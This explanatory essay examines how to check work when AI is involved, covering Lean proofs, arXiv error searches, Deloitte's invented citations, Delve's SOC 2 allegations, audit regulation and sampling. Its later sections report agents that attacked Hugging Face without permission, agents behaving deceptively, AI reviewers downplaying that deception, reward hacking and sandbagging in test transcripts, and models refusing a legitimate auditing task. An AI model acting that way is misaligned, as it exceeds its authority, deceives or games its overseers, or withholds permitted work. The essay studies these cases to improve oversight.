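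The Lean code that accompanies a paper does not always cover the paper's main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered more than that, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might well assume it did. Three papers without Lean code have been withdrawn because of a misplaced minus sign.

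Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that checking that a statement matches its Lean version "needs human experts to read the Lean code". These experts have much less to read than the full proof if the statement uses definitions others have already vetted. For the Stafford paper, people and AI compared the printed and formal versions step by step until neither had further objections.

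AI can also test a specification for flaws. If asked for the most trivial program that satisfies the first sorting specification, a good model would surely suggest one that always returns the empty list. It could also try to prove from the specification that 3000, 1200, 3000 must become 1200, 3000, 3000, and its failure would reveal the gap. A model that hasn't seen the original English could also translate the Lean statement back into English, and a person could compare the two versions. None of these methods guarantees that the statement is right, but each gives the expert something specific to check.

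Google DeepMind has tried this kind of translation on about 28,000 papers, using Gemini 4 to turn them into Lean. The records for 1,109 papers mark a key claim as refuted, according to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026). DeepMind cautions that a mismatch does not mean the paper is wrong. The AI may have refuted its own mistranslation, as with Fermat and zero. According to the notice on Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, people still need to verify that the statements are faithful.

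A correct statement with a valid Lean proof can also have a faulty written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who borrows a step from the paper can't assume that Lean checked it. One solution is to build on the Lean code itself, as *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) does with another OpenAI result.

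### Searching for counterexamples

Most mathematics papers have no formal proof, but AI can still test their theorems by looking for counterexamples, which are cases where a theorem fails. For example, the number 2 is a counterexample to the claim that all primes are odd. A counterexample may take a lot of work to find but is usually much easier to check.

Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reported on such a search in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, October 2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review, and look for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then checked and graded by severity. The papers form an earlier group, from January 2025 to July 2026, and a later group, from August and September 2026.

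| Result | 656 earlier papers | 137 later papers |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge: the meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

Major errors were found in 39 of the earlier papers and 2 of the later ones. At the earlier rate, about 8 of the later papers would have had one. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap, but with only 2 such papers, the true rate for the later group could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The rise in papers with no counterexample is based on many more cases and is harder to attribute to chance.

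Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds, as many colleagues have told him they do. If so, the papers now contain fewer of the errors that such a check can find. He also suggests that newer papers are partly AI-generated, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument, in which case some of the errors may still be there. More than a quarter of arXiv papers from the later period acknowledged AI use. The post describes the two groups only by date, so a different mix of subjects could also have contributed.

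If authors ran a similar check before posting a paper, a clean result shows little more than that they ran it. The same is true when a supplier and a customer use the same AI reviewer. A search for counterexamples also can't detect a flawed proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. To estimate how many major errors remain, researchers could have specialists or a proof checker examine a random sample of later papers that passed.

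### From theorems to software

Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean began as a Microsoft project for proving code correct. Con-leche shows that AI can now produce a useful program together with such a proof. A proof covers every possible input, whereas StrongDM's hidden scenarios cover only the situations someone thought to include. But the method needs a formal specification, which is fairly easy to write for sorting or a proof checker and very hard to write for a pleasant website or a useful report.

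The payroll firm could have a proof that, while the extra login step is switched on, its login software never admits an administrator without a second code. The proof would still be valid on the day the engineer switched that step off, but it wouldn't cover logins made without the step. Lean can't establish which settings a server is using, because that can't be derived from axioms. Similarly, a consultant could invent a report's figures and then supply a formal proof that its totals follow from them.

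## Customers who relied on a consultancy report and on security certificates

In 2025 Deloitte Australia gave Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) a report that cited nonexistent books, though nobody has shown that Deloitte invented any figures. DEWR had hired Deloitte to check one of the department's own systems. In 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American company that sells compliance software, of supplying security audit reports with the auditor's conclusions already filled in, which is potentially worse. Delve denies the accusation.

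### What the department bought

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework includes a computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. After a series of IT problems, and doubts about whether some payment cancellations were lawful, the department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to check whether the system worked as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Brookes reports in *‘Failure on top of failure’* that the review found faults in the technology, design and governance so serious that nobody could be sure the automated decisions were valid.

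The department looked at the footnotes before it accepted the report. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final version was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues". Three were links to pages that no longer loaded, six were links broken by stray spaces, and three concerned page numbers. The department later released the list under freedom-of-information law. The citations of the invented books had no links, so testing links could not have exposed them.

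### Books and a quotation that did not exist

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, flagged more than a dozen non-existent references in the report, according to VTNews' *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*. The department learned of the problem on 22 August from a journalist, whose questions appear in letters and emails it released. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited one of them on five pages. Crawford confirmed that neither existed, though she had written a book and some blog posts with similar titles. A 2012 law journal article cited in the report also appeared not to exist.

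Five days later the journalist sent questions about *Amato*, a court case on welfare debts. Deloitte's report had attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, and misspelled the judge's name. The orders contained neither the sentences nor any paragraphs with those numbers. In three places the report also gave *Amato* the case number of an unrelated migration dispute.

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to help analyse computer code. On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, complained that Deloitte had apologised to her department for badly transcribed references without saying that AI was the cause. She asked for the final instalment back,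 and Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the contract's value.

Deloitte sent corrected documents on 26 September, after a review led by its chief risk officer. The accompanying letter describes a new passage about the AI use that the department had agreed to, but doesn't mention the AI used on citations. In October, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes". By December 2025 the partner responsible was leaving the firm and the Department of Finance was checking Deloitte's work for other departments, according to an Australian Financial Review story reposted by Media Dragon (2025). DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) says that a further corrected version replaced the September one in February 2026.

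### Did the errors matter?

Deloitte maintained throughout that the corrections did not affect its findings. This is plausible for the findings about the computer system, which came from interviews, internal documents and an analysis of the code, not from the invented law book.

But one footnote mattered more than Deloitte acknowledged. Deloitte also wrote a shorter summary of the main report's conclusions. The original version, DEWR's *Statement of Assurance*, lists a review of academic literature among Deloitte's methods, with a footnote giving one of Crawford's non-existent books as an example. Nobody can have reviewed that book, so the footnote made a false statement about the work the customer had paid for. In the corrected version, Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte wrote that the updates "in no way impact or affect the substantive content".

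A spreadsheet among the released papers, apparently the department's own check of the footnotes, lists Deloitte's replacement for the invented reference, a real work that Crawford co-wrote. The replacement corrects the footnote but doesn't show that anyone had read the new source before writing the sentence that cites it.

### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

A customer who checks references has to find out whether each source exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The faults in Deloitte's report needed different amounts of reading:

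| Fault | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Books that do not exist | Search a library catalogue for the titles |
| A case number that belongs to another case | Look up the number and compare the names |
| A quotation that the judge's orders do not contain | Search the text of the orders |
| A real article, reportedly cited for something it does not argue | Read the article and compare it with the sentence |

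Ordinary software can search catalogues and court records cheaply, but it must compare the details. A program that checked only whether the case number existed would have found a real case and reported no problem.

A failed search doesn't prove that a source is invented, either. The spreadsheet has 45 entries for the shorter document and marks 13 of them for review. The checker couldn't find four sources, but three were cited as government factsheets or overviews, which departments often remove from their websites. Most of the other marked entries had smaller faults, such as a wrong date, the wrong parliamentary committee or two authors with their first names mixed up. The spreadsheet marks Deloitte's interview records as accurate, with a note that they are on file and not public, so an outside reader couldn't check them.

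The spreadsheet has columns for a link and for notes, but none for whether the source supports the sentence. One of the journalist's questions was about a source that did not. Deloitte had cited an article by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney under a wrong title, reportedly to justify a point about designing software in modules. According to the journalist, the article argues against attaching excessive conditions to welfare. Correcting the title would have let the reference pass any check that the source exists, but would not have fixed the more serious fault, that the article does not support the point.

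AI models can probably do much of this reading now. The best ones find nearly all the errors that researchers insert into reports of clinical trials as a test, and comparing one sentence with one article is usually easier. But those errors could be found by reading the report alone, whereas a citation checker also needs the cited work, which may be behind a paywall. Many cases are also less clear than Carney's. If an article found that automation *may* have increased mistakes at one agency, and a report cites it as showing that automation increases mistakes, someone has to decide whether the difference matters to the customer.

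A model without access to a search engine or catalogue would be a poor check even on whether a cited work exists. It would have to rely on its training data to assess whether a title sounds right, and the invented titles do, since each is attributed to a real scholar and a real publisher and fits the scholar's usual subject. A language model that produced such a title because it was plausible may well rate it as plausible when checking it, which is a very simple case of correlated errors.

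The draft had at least 138 footnotes. If reading the relevant pages took half an hour for each, at A$200 an hour, checking them all would have cost about A$14,000, or 3% of the contract price. Deloitte should have paid for that check, since it was selling assurance. The department could reasonably have checked just 20 footnotes at random and sent the report back if it could not find one of the cited books.

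### What a SOC 2 report is

The department could look up Deloitte's sources in a library, but a company that buys online software usually has no similar way to check the supplier's security. It therefore asks for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which is an independent accountant's signed opinion on the supplier's controls over customer data. The supplier chooses and pays the accountant, but the report is mainly for the supplier's customers.

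A SOC 2 examination can cover security, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy, or only some of these. Two suppliers can therefore both have a SOC 2 report although their auditors examined quite different things. For this reason, Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. She also says that the report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts.

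In the report, the supplier describes its systems, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor tests the controls and writes the results and the overall opinion. A Type II report covers how the controls worked over a period, often several months.

At the payroll firm, an auditor might have tried to log in to a sample of servers with only a password. If the firm had 20 servers and the auditor tested 5 chosen at random, the chance of testing the one with the extra login step switched off would have been 25%. So the auditor could have missed that server and still written an honest SOC 2 report. But unlike the questionnaire, the report would have been based on an actual test.

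### The allegations against Delve

Delve's software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of its customers that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports had been publicly accessible, and that Delve had written the auditors' parts. In March 2026, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, published an analysis of the leaked files. The writer, who is anonymous, claims to work for one of the customers. The main allegations are:

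- One sentence about security software appears in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, in the section where each company describes its own systems.
- Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion, although the customer had not yet supplied a description of the company, a diagram or a signature.
- All 259 Type II reports gave the same results, including that four controls could not be tested because nothing had happened that would test them.
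- Somebody had entered "g" as a company's name, apparently to try out the system, and this had produced a draft complete with an independent auditor's report.

The figure of 493 comes from a search for a single sentence, so it does not show that 493 whole reports were identical. However, DeepDelver claims that reports generally differed only in a short company description, a network diagram, a staff chart and a signature.

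Delve advertised AI agents that would collect evidence and write reports. DeepDelver says the product contained hardly any AI and relied on forms that Delve had filled in beforehand, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. If that is right, we can learn little from the case about the quality of AI-generated work, because a company could have done the same thing without AI.

When a customer sent DeepDelver's employer a security questionnaire, Delve's AI answered about 70% of the questions from the employer's written policies. Those policies described security tests that nobody had carried out, so the AI's answers did too. DeepDelver admits that the employer noticed and kept quiet because it wanted the sale.

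### Delve's reply

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies that it issues audit reports or produces fake evidence. It says it gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for customers to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Delve describes its board minutes and policies as templates that customers must revise, and says reports share wording because companies adopt standard sets of controls.

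The point about wording is partly right, because if 300 companies promise to encrypt their laptops, their auditors have little reason to describe the promise in 300 ways. But standard controls would not explain why a draft contained test results before the customer had described its systems, or why the same things had not happened at any of the companies.

For example, in each of the 259 Type II reports, the auditor stated that they could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. If each company independently had a 90% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 statements would be true is 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion.

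Delve could answer that these were only drafts and that auditors replaced such statements after testing. DeepDelver says that comparisons with final reports showed no changes except a digital signature. That wouldn't prove that no testing took place, since an auditor might test everything and leave the wording alone. The auditors' working papers could settle the question, because they should record what each auditor tested and when.

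Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, also disputes DeepDelver's motives. In April, he wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen its data and used it in a smear campaign. He said the posts contained fabrications and selective quotations, and ignored more than 600 automated tests. A hostile source doesn't make a leaked document false, though an attacker might well choose the worst examples. Kaushik had confirmed in December that a document with links to draft reports had been public, as Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* also reports.

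### One report or hundreds

A customer's AI could have found some faults by reading just one of these reports. According to DeepDelver, the Type II reports listed cybersecurity insurance as a control, but the result beside it was about security incidents and did not mention insurance. One company claimed that its audit covered all five subjects, although the listed tests dealt only with security. A model that compares each control with its result should detect both faults.

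However, Delve or any other template supplier could quickly correct these faults, and every later report would look better without any additional testing. A sentence such as "the auditor inspected the settings and found no exceptions" reads the same whether or not the auditor opened the settings.

Comparing many reports provides evidence that no single report contains. A customer with a thousand suppliers could remove the company names and dates from their reports and search for identical passages. The search should ignore the standard lists of controls and cover the parts that ought to differ, such as system descriptions, sample sizes and events during the period. DeepDelver did much of this with plain text searches. A language model would help mainly by matching passages that mean the same thing in different words.

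Few customers hold enough reports to compare them. A business with 20 suppliers might have only one report produced with a given vendor's software. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that SOC 2 reports are restricted to specified readers, so customers can't simply pool theirs. The article, which appeared a month before DeepDelver's post, quotes an auditor who said of some high-volume firms that "you can compare any five of their reports" and find only the logo changed.

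The method will also get weaker, because a dishonest producer could ask a language model to reword every report and invent a different number of departed customers for each. Customers would then have to obtain evidence from outside the report, as some already do. DeepDelver writes that certain large companies would not take the SOC 2 report at face value and asked to see the results of a penetration test, in which a specialist tries to break into the system. DeepDelver's employer had never had one done, and it lost several sales while it tried to catch up.

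### What has happened since March

Delve first offered its customers free re-audits and free penetration tests, while repeating its denial. In the April statement, Kaushik apologised for falling short of the company's standards. He said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet those standards and had halted all automation that interacted with audits. Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, had parted ways by 4 April, according to Infinity Compliance. Some customers' risk teams began to require independent verification before relying on documents obtained through Delve, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

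The AICPA has acted on the wider problem without naming Delve. Other accountants inspect the work of American audit firms in a process called peer review. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that in May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see signs of risk, such as implausibly short timetables, they should examine several files, often about five, and look for risk assessments, sample sizes and tests that are identical across them. A firm that fails its peer review may have to change its procedures or pay for an outside review of its completed work.

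Comparing five files should easily catch a firm that copies everything. If half of a firm's reports come from a template, five files chosen at random have an 81% chance of including at least two copies. If only one report in ten comes from a template, the chance is 8%. The inspectors also read the auditors' working files, which customers never see, so they can notice missing work in other ways.

Firms need an inspection only every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A new firm's first is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, according to Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*. A new firm that signed 1,000 reports a year could issue 1,500 before anyone inspected its work. During that time, its customers could truthfully say that their auditor was enrolled in the inspection programme.

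### Why customers often do not look

DeepDelver claims that many large buyers never opened the SOC 2 report and just ticked a box. DeepDelver is an interested party, but accountants describe the market similarly. According to the Journal of Accountancy, many suppliers seek the reports because contracts require them, and a cheap one may satisfy the contract. A report on file lets the purchasing manager get the software and the supplier make the sale. If something later goes wrong, the manager can also point to an auditor's signed opinion.

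Skipping the check may be sensible for each individual customer. Suppose that a thorough check costs $1,000, that 5% of reports have no real testing behind them, and that a supplier with such a report has an extra 2% chance of a breach costing the customer $500,000. The expected benefit of the check is 0.05 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $500, half its cost. But if the supplier has 200 such customers, one check shared among them would have an expected benefit of $100,000. The customer's calculation also leaves out the losses of employees whose bank details leak.

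A SOC 2 report is supposed to be that shared check. But the supplier chooses the auditor and may not rehire one who finds many problems. Compliance software can make this worse if the software vendor refers most of the auditor's clients. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about contracts that make them financially dependent on such a vendor or let the vendor control their access to evidence.

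Cheaper AI review changes the customer's calculation less than it might appear. Suppose an AI reads a report for $10 but detects only one in ten of the reports that have no testing behind them. On the figures above, its expected benefit is $50, so the customer should use it. But nine tenths of the risk remains, and a purchasing manager with a clean AI review on file has one more reason not to spend the $1,000.

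Customers check reports more carefully when a bad one would soon cost them money. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) notes that a company's own auditors may reject a SOC report they consider unreliable, which makes the company's audit more expensive and delays it. KPMG sells SOC audits and benefits from this warning, but the incentive is real. A finance director who could face a larger audit bill in March has a reason to ask in January who tested the payroll supplier's controls, and how.

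## Auditors who use AI to read evidence

The finance director's auditors may also be using AI. Accounting firms now have tools that summarise a client's board minutes, read its contracts and pick out unusual transactions. The auditor still signs an opinion that investors and lenders rely on, so the firm has to decide how much of the reading it can leave to these tools.

### What the UK regulator advises

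The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) advises audit firms on tools built around language models, including agents that carry out several steps on their own. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator and as a response to firms' rapid adoption of AI rather than to bad audits.

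The FRC defines a human in the loop as someone who "directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs" while it runs. This is a weak condition because any one of the three is enough. An auditor who types a request and pastes the answer into the file unread has directed the system, and so meets the definition. A client told that a firm keeps a human in the loop should therefore ask what that person reads.

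The FRC groups the dangers to audit quality under three headings:

- **The output is deficient.** The AI may invent information, leave something out, distort it, reason badly or contradict itself. A person can also cause the fault by asking the wrong question. If an auditor asks for an assessment of each control separately, the AI may approve three controls over payments without noticing that all three depend on the same employee.
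- **The auditor misuses a sound output.** An AI might correctly list all the leases in a set of contracts. An auditor who takes the list for a full summary may never look for the client's other obligations.
- **The firm's method is wrong.** An AI can read every contract where people used to test a few, but its reading of each one may be less conclusive than a proper test. A firm that treats the two as equal will claim more assurance than it has.

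Firms can reduce the first danger through tool design, testing before release, staff training and rules, and human review. The FRC lets them rely more on some of these measures and less on others, so a tool that does consistently well in tests may need less review afterwards. It also suggests having one model review another's work, or prompting the same model again with different priorities. The second review will probably miss some of the same faults, as happened in the experiments on pairs of AI reviewers.

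Responsibility stays with the audit firm and with the "Responsible Individual", the person who signs the opinion. The FRC says its guidance doesn't change this.

The FRC itself published a web version of the guidance that was converted by an AI tool, with a notice that no human has verified the conversion. One sentence on the page stops halfway and starts again. The risk is small because the notice sends readers to the original PDF, but an AI summary of board minutes is useful only if the auditor doesn't always have to go back to the minutes.

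### Two examples, with very different amounts of reading

The FRC works through two hypothetical AI tools. The first summarises board minutes. It numbers the passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year and combines the results, citing a passage for every point. The auditor must still read all the minutes, but the summary directs their attention and may reveal something they would have overlooked. The FRC thinks a more elaborate tool might one day make the full reading unnecessary, but the firm in its example doubts that current models are consistent enough.

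The second tool reads all of a client's sales contracts for signs that the client may have recorded revenue wrongly, such as refund terms or payments that depend on a later event. It gives each contract a risk score. Auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold in detail, and by default nobody individually reviews the AI's decisions on the rest.

This can be worthwhile even if the AI makes mistakes. Suppose a client has 10,000 contracts, and 20 of them led it to record revenue wrongly. An auditor who tests 60 contracts at random has only an 11% chance of picking any of the 20. An experienced auditor would choose better than at random, but could not read all 10,000 before choosing. An AI that reads them all might flag 100, including 16 of the 20. It would miss four, but the auditors would have the other 16 to examine. The FRC says more generally that a firm may accept a higher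 risk of faulty AI output if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a serious misstatement.

The weak point is the contracts below the threshold, because testing the flagged contracts will reveal false alarms but not much about what the AI missed. In the example, the AI asks a person for help when its confidence is low, and auditors watch for signs of problems with its scores. But Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that models' confidence was a poor guide to which research papers needed a human check, so the AI may not ask for help with the contracts it gets wrong.

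The firm therefore relies mainly on the tests it ran before releasing the tool. The FRC calls these a good proxy for performance in use, which is reasonable as long as the client's contracts resemble the ones in the tests. A random check of the contracts below the threshold would show whether they do, but the example doesn't include one.

### Nobody has measured whether AI improves audits

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms approve and monitor their automated tools, some of which use AI. None of the firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used a tool, typically because they needed the number for licensing.

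Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) reported that one unnamed firm was an exception. But according to the FRC, that firm's targets were for how often staff used certain tools, so it could have met them even if the tools had made audits worse. The firms described their practices in 2024, when they used generative AI for chatbots and similar help but not yet to gather audit evidence. Some may have started measuring AI's effect on quality since then.

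American regulators have been slower to give advice. In November 2025 Christina Ho, a member of the US audit regulator's board, said the regulator had fallen behind and that firms needed clear principles for validating AI models and controlling their quality, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025).

Inspectors at the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, found far fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024 of the four largest firms giving an opinion without enough evidence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that chance alone would produce an improvement this large only about once in 14,000 times. Better auditing could explain it, but so could different inspection methods or a more lenient regulator. The post expresses the hope that the PCAOB's staff are studying whether new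 techniques or technology contributed. EY, one of the four firms, credits simpler and more standardised procedures, and it introduced its newest AI tools too late to affect these results.

Britain's FRC inspected 116 audits and judged that 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier, according to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026). Even if the audits had been chosen at random, a sample this small would leave an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way, enough to hide a modest improvement or decline due to AI. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) still reports weaknesses where auditors must use judgement and challenge the client, as with valuations and provisions for future losses.

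The FRC notes that when a few teams try out a new AI tool, they often carry out the usual procedure in full as well. Firms could use these trials to compare the two methods directly by recording which problems teams find with each.

### An investigation too large for people to read

Unlike an accounting firm, the evaluation group METR had little choice about how much reading to give to AI in one investigation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what had happened.

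The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. Semafor compares their total length to 10,000 novels. At 100,000 words a novel and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 67,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, to read them once. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 a transcript.

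The agents searched the whole collection twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour. They rated the relevant passages from 1 to 5 and explained each rating. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, then wrote up their findings. The investigators read these write-ups and looked up selected passages in the original transcripts.

This arrangement left the investigators dependent on the company they were investigating. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and credits, and could redact confidential details from the published report. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. METR took no payment, and the report says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

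### What went wrong with the AI's reading

Wijk and colleagues write that they "heavily delegated" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents" and expect that some errors remain. While preparing an early chart, one agent missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent failed to say plainly that another agent had behaved deceptively. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, but it had the same bias and made the account less accurate by suggesting that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was.

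The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them on purpose. They noticed no lies, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed them.

Using AI cut the reading from 10,000 novels' worth to a few, but that was still too much for three investigators to read properly in six days at OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often didn't put the most important findings near the top. The investigators had little or no time to read and use the results of three of the twelve searches.

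Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say no team could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available. Both claims are believable and together make a fair case for using AI here, provided readers treat the results as less certain than those of an ordinary investigation.

### How METR checked the analysis

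The investigators most often checked the AI's work by looking up passages it had picked out. This can show whether a reported finding is real but not what the AI missed. They also read some random passages, but these were a tiny part of the large collection.

Wijk and colleagues had a better way to test whether they had all the relevant transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the incident and had an AI agent search for the transcript each one came from. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely or certain source for another six. They conclude that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. That is slightly overstated, because one failure in 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with nearly 5% of the messages having come from agents outside the collection. The conclusion also assumes that the AI matched the messages correctly.

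In an earlier version of this test, the AI searched about 285 transcripts and found the source of only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found 6, so the first search had missed at least half of the sources they contained. The first search was still useful because its low count indicated that the collection was badly incomplete. After a larger test of its own, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

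The investigators could check times more rigorously. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so software estimated this from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The investigators hid about 139,000 of these known times, one at a time, and compared each with the software's estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the worst was about nine hours off, and known times tend to cluster, which makes the hidden ones easy to estimate. The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found errors of a few minutes at most.

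The AI's findings also depended on what it was told to look for. An early search for deception missed one type of misconduct. Investigators later wrote a search specifically for it, and follow-up work found at least 96 cases. AI reviewers of scientific papers likewise found many more errors when their instructions specified what to compare.

The timeline in the METR report deserves more trust than its statements that the investigators found no sign of something. The investigators could compare the times with outside records, but they may have missed evidence when a search found nothing.

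### A test of AI auditors with known answers

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) examines how often AI auditors miss misconduct. Hall and Thompson tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on agent transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled for METR. Some transcripts contained reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a test to get a better score. Others contained sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately hides what it can do. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused the task, though Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have got them to do it.

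An auditor that flags transcripts more readily catches more misconduct but also raises more false alarms. When they wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts the figure for reward hacking at about 98%.

When misconduct is rare, most of the transcripts an AI auditor flags can be false alarms, even if its false-alarm rate is only 5%. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor that catches 80% of them finds 160 and misses 40. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, or 490. Someone then has to read 650 transcripts, about three quarters of which contain no sandbagging, and still won't see the 40 that the auditor missed.

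Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are unsuitable when it is vital to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The estimate works because the auditor's mistakes can be subtracted. If it flags a share f of transcripts, catches a share r of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share a of the rest, then

share that are bad = (f − a) / (r − a).

In the example, f is 6.5%, r is 80% and a is 5%, which gives the correct answer of 2%. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 4% or 6% instead of 5%, the same 650 flags would imply that 3.3% or 0.7% of the transcripts were bad. Such errors matter much less when misconduct is common. If 20% of transcripts were bad, the same change would move the estimate only to about 21% or 19%.

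Most of the sandbagging cases came from agents instructed to do badly, and unprompted sandbagging may look different. The test also treats the human labels as correct, so an AI that noticed something the labellers had missed would have been marked as raising a false alarm. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model is too lenient towards other models from the same company, which METR had reason to fear.

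### Checking a sample of what the AI cleared

If auditors can't measure in advance how much the AI misses, they can do so during the audit by checking a random sample of what it cleared. Suppose an AI reads 50,000 invoices, flags 2,000 and clears the rest. People examine every flagged invoice. They then pick 300 of the 48,000 cleared invoices at random, check each one against the order, the delivery note and the bank record, and find nothing wrong.

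If a share p of the cleared invoices contained errors, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% for p = 1%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the cleared invoices contain errors. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a sample with no errors is 3 divided by the number checked.

A sample of 300 invoices with no errors gives almost the same upper limit on the error rate whether the AI cleared 48,000 invoices or 48 million, so the sample can stay about the same size as the AI's workload grows.

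But the calculation assumes that the people would have noticed every error in their sample. If they catch only a share s of errors, each invoice they check reveals an error with probability s × p, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 1% / s.

| Share of errors people catch (s) | Limit after 300 clean checks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 9.9% |

At 70%, up to about 680 of the 48,000 cleared invoices could contain errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the errors. If each is £50, they total up to about £34,000, which a large company's auditors could ignore.

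An audit firm can estimate s by slipping invoices with known errors into the sample. It should choose errors that are hard to spot, because the ones the AI missed are often hard for people too. The checkers also shouldn't see the AI's reasons for clearing an invoice, because those reasons could lead them to accept its mistakes, as in the experiment with news articles.

If the auditors find one error in the 300, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, without allowing for any errors they missed. They should also find its cause, because a faulty rule may have let through hundreds like it. They need a new sample for each new version of the model, because the old sample covers only what the previous version cleared.

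### Machine review in lawsuits

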